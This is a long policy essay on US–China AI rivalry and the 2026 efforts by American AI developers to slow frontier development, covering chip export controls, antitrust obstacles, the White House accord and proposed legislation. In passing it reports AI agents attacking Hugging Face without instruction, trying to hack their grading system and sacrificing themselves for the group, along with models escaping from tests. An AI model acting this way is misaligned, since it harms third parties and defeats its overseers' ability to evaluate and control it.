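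The United States could gain more time if China also slowed down, either because it lacked chips or by agreement. Amodei supports both export controls on chips and coordination with China. Anthropic's 2026 paper on AI leadership describes a scenario in which the United States closes the loopholes in its export controls. The Decoder's *Anthropic frames AI competition with China* reports that the American lead in this scenario is 12 to 24 months, about as much delay as Amodei hopes for.

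Some Chinese progress depends on American progress, which the calculation doesn't account for. Developers can improve a model cheaply by training it on a stronger model's answers, a technique called distillation. The Decoder reports that Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using roughly 24,000 fraudulent accounts to generate more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. If American developers slowed down, their Chinese rivals would have less to copy, so the lead would shrink less than the table suggests. This effect is probably limited, because Brookings' *Competing AI strategies for the US and China* argues that distillation can improve models only so far and that Chinese developers have made innovations of their own.

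Uncertainty about the size of its lead over China further limits how long the United States could slow AI development. An American government that thought the lead was between four and eight months would have to plan for four, and it would probably want to speed up again well before China caught up.

### Three objections to the race

In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman argue that the case for racing to build superintelligence undermines itself, because the more decisive the technology would be, the more reason China has to attack an American project before it succeeds, and the more harm the system could do if its makers lost control of it. This objection is strong against a government openly trying to dominate its rival. It is weaker against Amodei's position, because he wants to use a lead to make development safer, though Chinese leaders may not see the difference.

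In *Against racing to AGI*, Leonard Dung and Max Hellrigel-Holderbaum doubt that the winner could completely dominate the loser. If the winner's advantage were smaller, the country in second place would lose influence and money but could still protect itself, and Amodei's limit would matter less. They also argue that a race leaves too little time for safety research to succeed, and that cooperation, perhaps backed by carefully designed deterrence, could secure most of the benefits at much lower risk. Cooperation would depend on China's willingness to take part.

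In *The Most Dangerous Fiction* (2025), Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a researcher at the University of Cambridge, finds little evidence that the Chinese government has been in an all-out race for superintelligence. He argues that American companies and politicians have helped create such a race by insisting that it already exists. The result is a security dilemma in which American leaders can point to China's response as proof that they were right.

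The American missile gap is a partial precedent. In 1960 Americans feared Soviet missiles that mostly didn't exist, and the false estimates helped speed up an American build-up. Americans could misjudge China's intentions in a similar way, but its AI capabilities are harder to misjudge because anyone can download and test its best open-weight models.

### How far ahead American developers are

Kyle Chan told a US House committee in April 2026 that China's top models trailed the American frontier by "several months or more". American models had a clear lead in mathematics, programming and long tasks that a model carries out on its own. Anthropic, which wants the US government to protect the lead, describes Chinese developers as "not far behind" in model intelligence.

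In December 2026 the best open-weight models were Chinese and still some months behind the strongest American models. That month, Sebastian Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* reported that Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro ranked first among open-weight models on an index by the independent tester Artificial Analysis. If the gap is about six months, a slowdown within Amodei's limit would have to be brief or slight unless China slowed down too.

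These comparisons mostly cover models that the public can use. The leading American developers also have stronger models they haven't released, so their lead may be larger than the comparisons show, and those unreleased models help build the next generation. A lead measured in months also doesn't correspond to a fixed gap in capability. If Amodei is right that progress has sped up drastically since the summer, a model six months behind is further behind in capability than it would have been two years ago.

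The American lead in computing power is much larger. Feith (2026), testifying to the Senate Banking Committee, cited an estimate that American companies would produce the equivalent of 6.89 million of Nvidia's B300 chips in 2026. The estimate for the Chinese company Huawei was between 62,000 and 160,000, so American production would be roughly 43 to 111 times as large. These figures overstate the difference in what developers can use, because American companies sell chips worldwide and Chinese developers can rent computing power abroad. Even so, the large American advantage in chips has so far produced only a modest lead in models.

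The advantage could matter more as AI systems do more of the research, because each automated researcher needs chips to run on. The American lead might then grow even if American developers devoted a larger share of their computing power to safety. But if good ideas matter more than the number of experiments, or if Chinese developers can keep copying American models, the lead could remain small. In Roussel and colleagues' model, near parity is the most dangerous position because it gives both states the strongest temptation to cut corners on safety.

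### What China is trying to build

China's published policy emphasises putting AI to use. According to Chan, the 2017 national plan and the newer "AI Plus" initiative are meant to bring AI into manufacturing, healthcare, scientific research, education and government services. Brookings finds that Chinese companies also prioritise adoption, at home and abroad, and that many release open-weight models for this reason. A company that wants as many users as possible has a reason to give its model away, but it would have a strong reason to keep the model secret if it expected the model to bring lasting military dominance.

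This supports Ó hÉigeartaigh, but it doesn't settle the question. Alibaba has said it is aiming for superintelligence, and the government could take over a company's work if that work became decisive. Chan also notes that China's military and security agencies have long sought to use AI for attack and defence. A chip shortage could lead a government to emphasise adoption even if it would have preferred to race to the frontier. Policies aimed at wide use can also produce more capable models, because factories and hospitals want better ones.

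In public, Xi Jinping has sounded more cautious about AI than Donald Trump. Naharnet's *China, US to open AI 'communication channel' after summit* (2026) contrasts Trump, who has repeatedly dismissed fears that AI could threaten humanity, with Xi, who said that the technology must develop under human control. Such statements required no sacrifice from Xi, and he made them while China was behind and would have gained from an American slowdown. Still, they are some evidence against the claim that only the United States has safety concerns.

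A developer's conduct is better evidence if caution means giving something up. In October 2026 Moonshot released Kimi K3.1 Pro after removing material about cyberattacks from its training data. The Next Web reported that this lowered the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%. Its predecessor scored 33%, so Moonshot gave up about a sixth of the improvement. Some of the lost capability probably had commercial value, because companies use the same skills to find weaknesses in their own systems.

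This safeguard also suits an open-weight model. Anyone who downloads one can retrain it to stop refusing dangerous requests, but can't as easily add knowledge it never learned. Still, Kimi K3.1 Pro is far better at hacking than the model it replaced, and the filtering addressed misuse without slowing development. Berkowitz observed in September that nobody in China was having the kind of "we'd-better-stop moment" that American executives were. Moonshot's decision shows that a Chinese developer will accept a modest loss for safety, but not that one would pause for months, which American developers have rarely done either.

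### What governments have agreed to

Governments have signed several statements about the dangers of AI since 2023, but none limits how fast anyone may develop it:

| Date | Agreement | Who accepted it | What it obliges them to do |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2023 | Bletchley Declaration | 28 countries and the European Union, including the United States and China | Nothing enforceable; they resolved to study the risks together |
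| February 2025 | Paris summit statement | About 60 countries, including China but not the United States or Britain | Nothing enforceable; they endorsed shared principles |
| September 2026 | Outcomes of the Washington summit | The United States and China | Hold talks and set up a channel for AI incidents |
| November 2026 | Shenzhen understanding | The United States and China, by the American account | Keep humans involved in military decisions |
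| 2027 (proposed) | Manchester Compact | G20 members, if they agree | Nothing yet |

At Bletchley Park in England, the United States and China acknowledged that the most capable models could cause serious, even catastrophic, harm. In Paris fifteen months later, China signed a broader statement in favour of open, inclusive and safe AI. The British government declined to sign because it wanted more practical detail on global governance and more attention to national security. The American vice president, JD Vance, warned the summit that too much regulation could kill the AI industry.

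The American government's general dislike of AI regulation explains these refusals more directly than fear of falling behind does. The Paris statement required no developer to slow down, so the United States could have signed it without losing any of its lead. However, Vance and his colleagues justified their dislike of regulation partly by the need to stay ahead.

Trump and Xi discussed AI at a summit in May 2026, according to the Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September* (2026). When Xi visited Washington that September, they agreed on a regular dialogue about AI's risks and benefits and a channel for communicating about AI incidents. The AI passage in China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *China and the United States Reach Eight Deliverables and Understandings* (2026) is three sentences long and doesn't define an incident, set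 a deadline for reporting one or set a penalty for failing to report one. The two governments also used different names for the subject. The White House statement, quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), uses "Super Intelligence", Trump's preferred term for AI in general.

The channel could still prevent a dangerous mistake. If an American AI system escaped from a test and attacked a Chinese hospital's computers, Chinese officials might think the American government had ordered the attack. A quick explanation could stop them from retaliating. Both governments benefit from avoiding such mistakes even if they continue to race, which probably made the channel easier to agree on than a limit would have been. Washington and Moscow similarly agreed to set up a hotline in 1963, nine years before they signed SALT I.

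But an incident channel does not let either government verify what the other is doing. Each decides what to report and may hide an embarrassing accident, as Soviet officials did after the anthrax leak at Sverdlovsk. The firms in Fudenberg and Koh's model keep to a slower pace because each can see how capable the other has become. Accident reports sent over a hotline reveal little about a rival's capabilities.

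The planned dialogue might eventually do more. Before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said he expected the two countries to exchange their best methods for testing advanced models before release. *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports both this statement and Trump's remark in September that he was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership. Trump's remark is direct evidence that rivalry makes him less willing to accept rules, but since he also dismisses the danger, he might oppose them even without a rival.

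After Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November, Bessent told CNBC that they had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. He said competition had "nothing to do with" the matter (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). He may be right, since neither country wants a machine to start a war by mistake, and keeping a human in charge of major operations doesn't slow the development of models.

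The terms of the agreement are also unclear. The account by China's state news agency, *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (Xinhua, 2026), reports Xi's call for AI to remain under human control but mentions no agreement on military decisions. In *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, Udinmwen (2026) points out that neither government has explained how the understanding will work. In 2024, Joe Biden and Xi affirmed that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. The new understanding covers more kinds of military action but would be harder for outsiders to check, because software can recommend a target and leave an officer only seconds to approve it.

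Britain wants to go further when it chairs the G20, a group of major economies, in 2027. In *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026), Andy Burnham called on countries to unite behind the principle that humans must always retain control over AI systems. *UK PM Burnham Puts Human Control of AI at Center* (EconoTimes, 2026) describes the proposed Manchester Compact, which would call for human intervention, incident reporting and independent safety checks. The independent checks, the part most relevant to verification, would go beyond anything the United States and China have agreed to.

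The G20 works by consensus and can't force its members to keep their promises, so even a successful compact would depend on national laws. Chatham House's *How the UK should push for safer AI* (2026) argues that Britain needs both the United States and China on board. Britain's AI Security Institute warned that current safety methods have "significant limitations" and that there is no reliable proof that they will work on more powerful systems, according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026). Governments that agreed to keep humans in control would therefore still not know how to show that a future model met that standard.

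### Why chip controls both protect the lead and complicate talks

The United States bans the sale of its most advanced AI chips to China. Chhabra (2025) told a Senate committee that access to these chips and the tools for making them was the most important factor the United States could control in keeping China from closing the gap. CSIS's *Countering China’s Challenge to American AI Leadership* argues that without the bans, the first cluster of a million AI chips might well have been built in China. It also quotes Wang Qi, then a vice-president in Tencent's cloud business, who called limited computing resources the most severe problem.

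Such complaints from Chinese executives are good evidence that the controls hurt, though the executives may also hope to win subsidies at home or looser rules abroad. Chan notes that Chinese developers, especially start-ups, also have less money to spend, so the controls don't account for the whole gap in computing power. American AI companies that support the controls also have a commercial interest in weaker Chinese competition.

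Chinese companies can get around the controls by renting American chips in other countries' data centres, and smugglers can divert chips to China. On 16 November 2026 the Commerce Department required overseas data centres that serve companies in countries such as China and Russia to identify their users. ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI* (2026) reports that the rule also tightened licensing for chip sales to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where the risk of diversion is higher than normal. If such rules slow Chinese developers, they allow the longer delays on the right of the table.

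Diplomacy can also weaken the controls. The Commerce Department issued its rule on the day Trump left for Asia to meet Xi. That day, Trump suggested that his commerce secretary might have held back earlier restrictions on Megaspeed, a Singapore company under investigation for diverting chips to China, to avoid a "blow up" in relations with Beijing. CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) lists the new curbs among the threats to the détente.

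The controls may also lead China to distrust American intentions, which is a deeper difficulty. Bessent says American developers must keep their lead because it is the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models. A Chinese official who hears this alongside a proposal for mutual pacing may conclude that the United States wants to keep China behind permanently. The trailing team in Armstrong's race has the same objection to an agreement that leaves the ranking unchanged, and the Soviet Union objected to the Baruch Plan on similar grounds.

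The controls also encourage China to make its own chips. Asia Times (2026) describes a consensus among Chinese commentators that further curbs will only push Chinese companies towards self-sufficiency. Bessent says China has ordered few of Nvidia's H200 chips, the most advanced it may buy under licence, because it is trying to build its own supply. He thinks it is probably many years behind. This is some of the best evidence for Ó hÉigeartaigh's view that the race reinforces itself. But China had begun seeking independence in chips well before the current controls, so the controls probably sped up an existing policy.

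Export controls don't make agreement impossible. The United States and its allies restricted sales of advanced technology to the Soviet Union throughout the Cold War, and the United States and the Soviet Union still signed SALT I. But by then the Soviet Union had more land-based long-range missiles than the United States, whereas China is far behind in chips. China may therefore demand access to better chips in return for slowing its AI development.

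The United States could meet that demand in steps, allowing China more chips as inspectors gained access to the data centres that used them. Each step would give up some of the American lead to learn more about how China was using its computing power. Amodei wants to keep the controls while talking to China, which avoids giving up that lead but leaves the United States with less to offer. If China learns to make enough advanced chips at home, American officials will lose both their main bargaining tool and the sales records that help them estimate China's computing power.

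## The attempts of 2026 to agree on a slower pace

A slowdown among American developers alone would need only an agreement between a few companies under one government, without a treaty or inspectors abroad. In 2026 the leaders of several of those companies said publicly that they wanted to slow down. July to December is therefore a fairly direct test of whether rivals who say they want to slow down can agree to do so.

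### What the employees asked for

The 1,171 employees who signed *Pacing the Frontier* in July wrote that society "may need the option to buy time" and asked only for help developing the tools to do so. They didn't ask anyone to slow down, so someone who thought the current pace was safe could sign without contradiction.

Two of the signatories who added personal comments described the problem differently. Leo Gao of OpenAI wrote that "no individual actor is willing to stop unilaterally". John Schulman, chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, signed because the statement would help establish "common knowledge" that coordination might be necessary. He also wanted companies to start designing ways to coordinate before the government got involved.

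Schulman's reason makes most sense if developers are in an assurance game, where each holds back only if it expects the others to. A public list that includes the chief scientists of OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta shows each company that senior people at its rivals are worried too and know the worry is mutual. In a prisoner's dilemma, the same list would change nothing, because each company would still gain by going fast. The statement can't show which game the companies are in, because they gave up nothing by signing it.

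### Amodei's essay and the replies

On 12 September, Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei, went further than the statement he had signed in July, writing in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that companies had to improve their models more slowly. He cited the recent acceleration in AI research and the July incident in which OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face. By his account, a swarm of AI agents attacked targets that nobody had asked them to attack and tried to hack the system grading them, and some sacrificed themselves for the success of the group.

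The attack did little damage. Amodei worried that within six to twelve months an equally misaligned but more capable swarm could take over the internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers, and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. He urged every frontier developer to act as if the incident had been its own.

He also explained why he had not supported a pause in 2023, when an open letter called for one. Models were then too weak to deceive anyone or carry out a cyberattack, so researchers would have learned little from studying them. He compared it to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He argued that researchers can learn a great deal about what goes wrong from today's models. The argument is reasonable, but his objection to the 2023 pause could also apply now. If superintelligent systems turn out to be very unlike current ones, a year spent studying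 current ones will improve safety less than he hopes.

Amodei proposed three steps:

- **Embedded evaluators.** Each frontier developer gives a team of outsiders continuing, employee-like access. Anthropic committed itself to this at once, and asked governments to require it of the others.
- **Democratic coordination.** Developers in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress.
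- **Global coordination.** Democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance.

Musk and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, both agreed within hours. *Sam Altman and Elon Musk back Dario Amodei's call to slow down* (Wheatley, 2026) reproduces Altman's post in full. Altman agreed that "we need to pace the frontier" and promised that OpenAI would also admit independent evaluators with employee-like access. According to a Google researcher who signed the July statement, Demis Hassabis, who leads Google DeepMind, had already said publicly that he supported being able to slow down.

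The executives were also under pressure from their own staff. The Times of Israel's *Anthropic boss urges AI slowdown* reports that a few days earlier the researcher Jacob Coxon, who had moved from OpenAI to Anthropic, left the industry and accused both companies of "gambling with our lives".

Altman's promise is an example of one developer's commitment spreading to another. But it concerned evaluators, whose presence doesn't necessarily slow a company down. In his post, he didn't name a model that OpenAI would hold back or a date on which it would start. Amodei's essay didn't commit Anthropic to a slower pace either. He thought limits on speed needed coordination across the industry, so the companies would have to talk to each other.

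### What embedded evaluators could verify

An auditor who arrives after a model is finished can test it, but can't easily tell how the company trained it or what the model did inside the company before the audit. Amodei wants embedded evaluators to check whether a company follows its own safety practices, report incidents, and assess the training process as well as the finished model. He calls this the key step for verifying any commitment on pace. But these evaluators could expose a secret breach early, as Fudenberg and Koh hope, only if they could tell the company's rivals or a regulator who would act on it. If they report to nobody outside the company, they may make that company safer, but they give its competitors no reason to slow down.

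Karpf doubts that the evaluators would be independent. Amodei cites bank supervisors, who sometimes work alongside a bank's staff. Karpf replies that supervisors are in the bank because the government requires it and can impose heavy fines. He thinks a better comparison is Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that audited the energy company Enron before its collapse. He also asks who would pay the evaluators. Anthropic advertises entry-level jobs at around $400,000 a year. An evaluator with the same skills on a fifth of that salary would sooner or later apply for a job at Anthropic, and one on a matching salary would depend on money from people invested in the company. Karpf also quotes another critic, SE Gyges, who objects that Anthropic can revoke any authority over it held by METR, the organisation Amodei names as an example.

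These objections apply more to voluntary evaluators than to evaluators in general. A government could charge every developer a fee, choose the evaluators itself and bar them from joining a company for some years after inspecting it. Qualified people would still be scarce, since few outsiders understand frontier models as well as the people who build them. Amodei reports in his second essay that Anthropic had begun working with embedded evaluators by the end of November.

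### Why an agreement to slow down may be illegal

Amodei warned that some useful forms of coordination were "legally challenging". Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American antitrust law, prohibits contracts, combinations and conspiracies "in restraint of trade". *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations* (Felstead, 2026) explains that courts apply this prohibition in two ways. They treat nakedly anti-competitive agreements, such as fixing prices or dividing up a market, as illegal *per se*. Once a plaintiff has proved that such an agreement exists, the companies can't defend it by showing that it did some good. Courts judge most other agreements by the *rule of reason*, weighing the benefits for competition against the harm.

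If three developers jointly design a test of whether a model can help someone make a biological weapon, they still compete for customers, and each may end up with a better product. A court would probably apply the rule of reason and might well approve. If the three instead agree not to release a more capable model before June, their subscribers keep paying for the old products, and none of the three can use a new model to win customers from the others. A court could see this as a restriction of output, one of the classic offences under the act. Even under the rule of reason, only benefits to competition count, so the companies couldn't be sure of winning by arguing that a slower race is safer.

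Felstead considers a more careful version, in which a company whose model fails a safety test notifies its competitors and they all pause until they have dealt with the risk. He thinks this could be the most practical and useful safety measure available, but that a court could still easily call it a restriction of output.

Antitrust law is concerned with agreements, so a company that slows down by itself faces much less legal risk. Felstead illustrates the difference with OpenAI's 2018 promise to stop competing with a safety-conscious project near AGI and start assisting it. The promise to stop competing might count as OpenAI's own decision, but assisting the other project presumably requires its consent, which may create an illegal agreement. Assistance is therefore an antitrust risk, although it is one of the few concrete ways to reduce the enmity in Armstrong's race.

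Fear of an antitrust case may already have limited cooperation. In 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models, but only those already released to the public. Felstead suspects that antitrust was a reason, but this is a guess, since either company might have refused to show a rival its unreleased work anyway.

The fear soon had a basis, when chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceX's AI business on 18 September, six days after the executives' posts. According to the Associated Press' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown* (2026), they alleged that the leaders' public support for slowing down amounted to an illegal agreement among competitors. The claim has an obvious weakness, because executives can support the same idea without agreeing to do anything. Altman's one specific promise was about evaluators, which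 don't reduce output. But even a failed lawsuit can discourage companies from talking, because each would have to pay lawyers and hand over internal messages. If the plaintiffs in an antitrust case win, they can normally collect three times their losses.

Amodei had asked the government for a narrow antitrust waiver to cover talks about safety, while Altman had said that safety work need not wait for one. Both positions are defensible. OpenAI needs nobody's permission to admit evaluators or to pause its own training, as it did twice that year. But it would need some legal protection to safely agree with Anthropic and Google that all three would train more slowly.

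Felstead describes several ways to provide that protection. The National Cooperative Research and Production Act already requires courts to judge qualifying joint research by the rule of reason, and limits damages to the plaintiffs' actual losses. It excludes agreements that restrict output, so Congress would have to amend it to cover a pause. The amendment might apply only for a limited time after a specific danger had appeared. Congress could also create an exemption like the one it gave companies in 2015 for sharing information about cyber threats. Without Congress, the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) could replace the guidelines on collaboration between competitors that they withdrew in December 2024. Developers could also ask the Justice Department how it would apply the law to a particular plan.

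The US Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) reports that most antitrust experts who answered a question from the Chamber in November opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators. Guidance would make it easier to share tests and reports of accidents. It would do less for a joint limit on speed, because regulators can promise not to bring a case but can't stop subscribers from bringing one.

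Antitrust law would be an obstacle to a private agreement on pace even if every developer wanted to slow down. But it doesn't forbid a company from slowing down alone, and it doesn't apply in the same way when a law orders every company to slow down, since companies that obey a law haven't conspired with each other. Developers who wanted a common rule therefore had to persuade the government to make one.

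### The White House accord

They had an opportunity on 29 September, when Trump met industry leaders at the White House. Six of them signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with him: Amodei, Musk, Sundar Pichai of Google, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, and Jensen Huang of Nvidia, which makes AI chips. No Chinese or European company signed.

The text is short. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, counts two pages, of which one holds the signatures. Most of the wording appears in webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026). Each company promises four layers of controls and audits:

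1. Internal controls monitor what its models can do and how well they are aligned, during both training and deployment. They cover cybersecurity, biological and chemical threats, and models that hack other systems.
2. An internal team checks that the controls work as intended and that someone fixes any problems.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator makes the same check.
4. An independent committee of the board of directors receives reports from all of them and makes sure that the company acts.

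The clause on hacking followed the companies' disclosures that their models had escaped from tests. Mascellino notes that Anthropic alone had reported four cases by then.

The auditors judge whether a company's controls are "operating as intended", and the company decides what it intends. One developer could require its models to refuse all help with dangerous biology, another could require only a warning, and both could pass. The accord therefore makes each company more likely to do what it set out to do, but does not give them a common standard. The companies agreed to meet regularly to formulate standards, which might produce one later.

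The accord covers part of the first step in Amodei's essay and little of the second. It calls for outside evaluators but doesn't promise them the continuing, employee-like access that he wanted. It directs their reports to the company's own board, so a rival or a regulator might never learn of a problem. It puts no limit on the rate of progress, and in Gan's model companies respond to such audits partly by going faster. A company that breaks the accord faces no penalty. Trump called it "morally binding", and *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026) reports that he suggested a committee of about ten people would "watch over the whole enterprise".

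Supporters of the accord interpreted it in different ways. Basu reports that Amodei called it only "a start", while David Sacks said that the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety. The document supports both readings. The text says it "may make sense to codify these steps into laws", but commits the companies to the steps whether or not that happens. Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, concluded that the United States would stick to self-regulation.

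Competition is one of several possible reasons the accord had no speed limit. As the competition argument predicts, the rivals agreed on audits, which would barely slow them, and left out the one measure that would have. But the companies weren't negotiating freely with each other. Their host opposed new safety rules and wanted them to police themselves, and a written promise to restrict output would have helped the case of the subscribers who had sued eleven days earlier. The meeting is better evidence that leading rivals can quickly agree on weak measures than that competition prevented stronger ones.

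### From a leaked bill to five principles

Anthropic had also been circulating a confidential AI bill in Congress, which Politico published on 16 October. The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026) reports that safety advocates called it weaker than the main bill already before Congress. Anthropic conceded that the bill's wording on state laws was "not precise enough" and said it would rewrite it.

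Six weeks later, on 30 November, Amodei published his own outline for legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. On each of the points that had drawn criticism, he now asked for something stricter:

| | Anthropic's leaked bill, October | Amodei's principles, November |
|---|---|---|
| Who tests the models | Evaluators who need no licence | Government agencies, or organisations they license |
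| When the government can block a model | When it shows a court that catastrophe is imminent | When the model presents an unacceptable risk, after a defined administrative process |
| State laws | The bill overrides some of them | States may go further in most areas |

The order of events suggests that the criticism had an effect, though Anthropic may already have planned some of the changes. The next draft that Anthropic gives to Congress will be better evidence of what it wants, because a bill commits its author to more than an essay does.

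*Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* (Stanton, 2026) describes the principles in detail. A developer would have to assess the risks whenever it began training a frontier model or using one internally, and disclose serious incidents. Models would have to be tested for dangers such as cyberattacks, biological weapons and loss of control, and the government could block training and internal use as well as public release. Embedded evaluators would be mandatory. Covering internal use matters because a model can do dangerous work, or help build its successor, long before customers see it.

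The other two principles concern speed. One is a limit to prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems improve themselves without human involvement. Amodei suggests a waiting period during which a company couldn't use a significantly more capable new model to improve future ones. The last is that the law should moderate how fast capabilities advance across the industry. Altman and Brockman proposed limits on AI capability the same day, so by then the leaders of both companies were asking for limits that the accord left out.

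Anthropic adopted its own waiting period of 14 days after it finishes training a model. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, citing Reuters, points out that this is much shorter than the 60 to 90 days Amodei proposes for the law. If a company trained a significantly better model every six months, a 14-day wait would keep the newest model out of research about 8% of the time, and a 60-to-90-day wait would do so between a third and half of the time. Even the longer wait would slow research by less than that, because staff could keep using the previous model.

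Amodei thinks at least 60 days is right when everyone has to wait, but his company accepts 14 when it waits alone. This difference is some of the best evidence in the whole sequence that rivalry matters. The company may also want to try out a new procedure on a small scale first, and The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) reports that the period could grow over time. Still, a developer that expected no disadvantage from waiting would have less reason to start so far below its own recommendation.

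Anthropic also postponed training its next model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks, to improve its alignment work and its security against theft. Amodei says no incident or suspected incident prompted the delay, whereas OpenAI's pauses followed attacks by its own models. Anthropic's delay is therefore the better example of a developer slowing down in advance, though it is short and outsiders have only the company's word for the reason.

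Investors didn't seem to mind the announcement. Anthropic was publicly traded by then, and Parekh reports that its shares rose by about 8% in early trading that day. One morning's price is weak evidence, but it doesn't fit well with the idea that shareholders punish any company that holds back. They may have thought that a six-week delay would cost Anthropic little, or that the rules Amodei was proposing would benefit the company.

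### Whose interests the rules would serve

If investors thought so, they shared that view with Amodei's critics. In September, Sacks dared Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down without waiting for the government, and said that a refusal would show they wanted regulatory capture, or rules that favour them.

When regulation benefits large companies, it is usually because it imposes costs that don't depend on a company's size. Suppose that risk assessments and evaluators cost every developer $20 million a year. A company with revenue of $20 billion would spend 0.1% of its revenue on compliance, while a start-up with revenue of $100 million would spend 20% and might give up. Lawmakers can prevent much of this by exempting small developers, as New York has done for those with annual revenue below $500 million.

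A speed limit, by contrast, most restricts the company that relies most on its own models for research, and Anthropic relies on them heavily. But if every developer slows down equally, the leader keeps its lead, as it does under an agreement in Armstrong's race. Anthropic could therefore benefit from a common limit even if it did not design the limit for that purpose.

Two of Amodei's positions count against the charge. Mowshowitz quotes him as saying that a federal law should leave states free to pass stricter ones in most areas, and that complying with it shouldn't protect a company from lawsuits over harm it has caused. A company that mainly wanted protection would ask for the opposite on both points. However, Anthropic's leaked bill did ask for something closer to the opposite on state laws. Anthropic has also partly accepted Sacks's dare, slowing down by a few weeks without a law requiring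 it. This shows some sincerity, but the delay is far shorter than the extra year or two that Amodei says the world could use.

Karpf shares Sacks's suspicion but thinks the problem is that the accord, which Sacks welcomed, leaves companies to police themselves. He believes Amodei's concern is sincere but argues that it comes second to his commercial ambitions, since Amodei wasn't worried enough to postpone selling shares. Karpf also thinks all three of Amodei's September steps would benefit Anthropic, and that the company could revise them whenever they got in its way. He therefore objects to letting the industry shape its own regulation, however good its leaders' intentions. He cites Lina Khan, a former head of the FTC, who says the commission could already do much more to hold AI companies liable for the harm their products cause.

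Karpf's description of Amodei as a believer in self-regulation was too strong even in September, when Amodei asked governments to make evaluators compulsory. In November Amodei wrote that "no one should trust self-regulation by large tech companies as a complete solution", because a single careless company could endanger the public even if all the others were safe. The two still disagree about who should write the rules. Karpf is right that a company with a stake in the answer shouldn't decide details such as which models count as significantly more capable. Enforcing existing law more strictly, as Khan suggests, would avoid that problem, but liability deters a company only up to the amount it can pay, and the disasters Amodei fears could cost far more. Amodei and Mowshowitz both want to keep liability and add regulation.

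A rule can both help Anthropic and reduce the danger. If a company would gain from a proposal, that is a good reason to read it closely, but it doesn't show that the proposal is wrong.

### What was binding by early December

Several laws already applied to frontier developers or were about to. The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026) summarises the state laws, Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) describes the audits that Illinois will require, and The Next Web has reported on the European Union's powers. None of these measures sets a limit on how fast a company may develop AI:

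| Measure | Position in early December 2026 | What a developer must do |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | In force since January 2026 | Publish a safety framework, protect whistleblowers, report critical incidents within 15 days |
| EU AI Act | Enforceable against general-purpose models since August 2026 | Submit to evaluation; risk restrictions on sales and fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
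| New York's RAISE Act | Takes effect in January 2027 | Publish a safety framework, report critical incidents within 72 hours |
| Illinois's SB 315 | Takes effect in January 2027 | Undergo yearly independent audits from 2028 |
| White House accord | Voluntary | Nothing enforceable |
| Anthropic's 14-day wait and delayed training | The company's own decisions | Nothing enforceable |
| Federal law on frontier AI | Not passed | Nothing yet |

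The European Commission's power to restrict sales comes closest to limiting the pace of development, since it could keep a dangerous model off a large market. But it wouldn't stop an American company from training the model or using it for research at home. New York can fine a company up to $1 million for a first violation, which is at most 0.2% of the yearly revenue of any company the law covers. These laws give outsiders more information about developers, which a future limit on pace would require, but they don't assure a developer that its rivals will slow down if it does.

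The federal government has so far tried more to restrain the states than to restrain AI companies. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) lists among the president's achievements a December 2025 executive order against the "inconsistent and costly compliance regime" that varying state laws create.

Congress may be more willing to act from January 2027, when Democrats take control of both chambers. A spokesperson for Chuck Schumer, their Senate leader, has said AI will be a top priority. Shobita Parthasarathy of the University of Michigan told Stanton that Republicans have "seen the consequences of their inaction" and may cooperate on safety. Steven Cohen of Columbia University expects the Trump administration to veto whatever passes, and thinks a bipartisan majority large enough to override it is possible but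 unlikely.

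## The dispute over how to measure capability and where to set a limit

By the end of November 2026, the leaders of OpenAI and Anthropic both wanted limits on AI capability, but the companies had not agreed on a unit for measuring it. OpenAI's chief scientist had proposed one on 22 November. Twelve days later, Anthropic's chief science officer explained why he thought it would fail if developers relied on it alone. The choice of unit matters commercially as well as scientifically, because it could determine which company reaches the limit first.

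### From predicting text to a common limit

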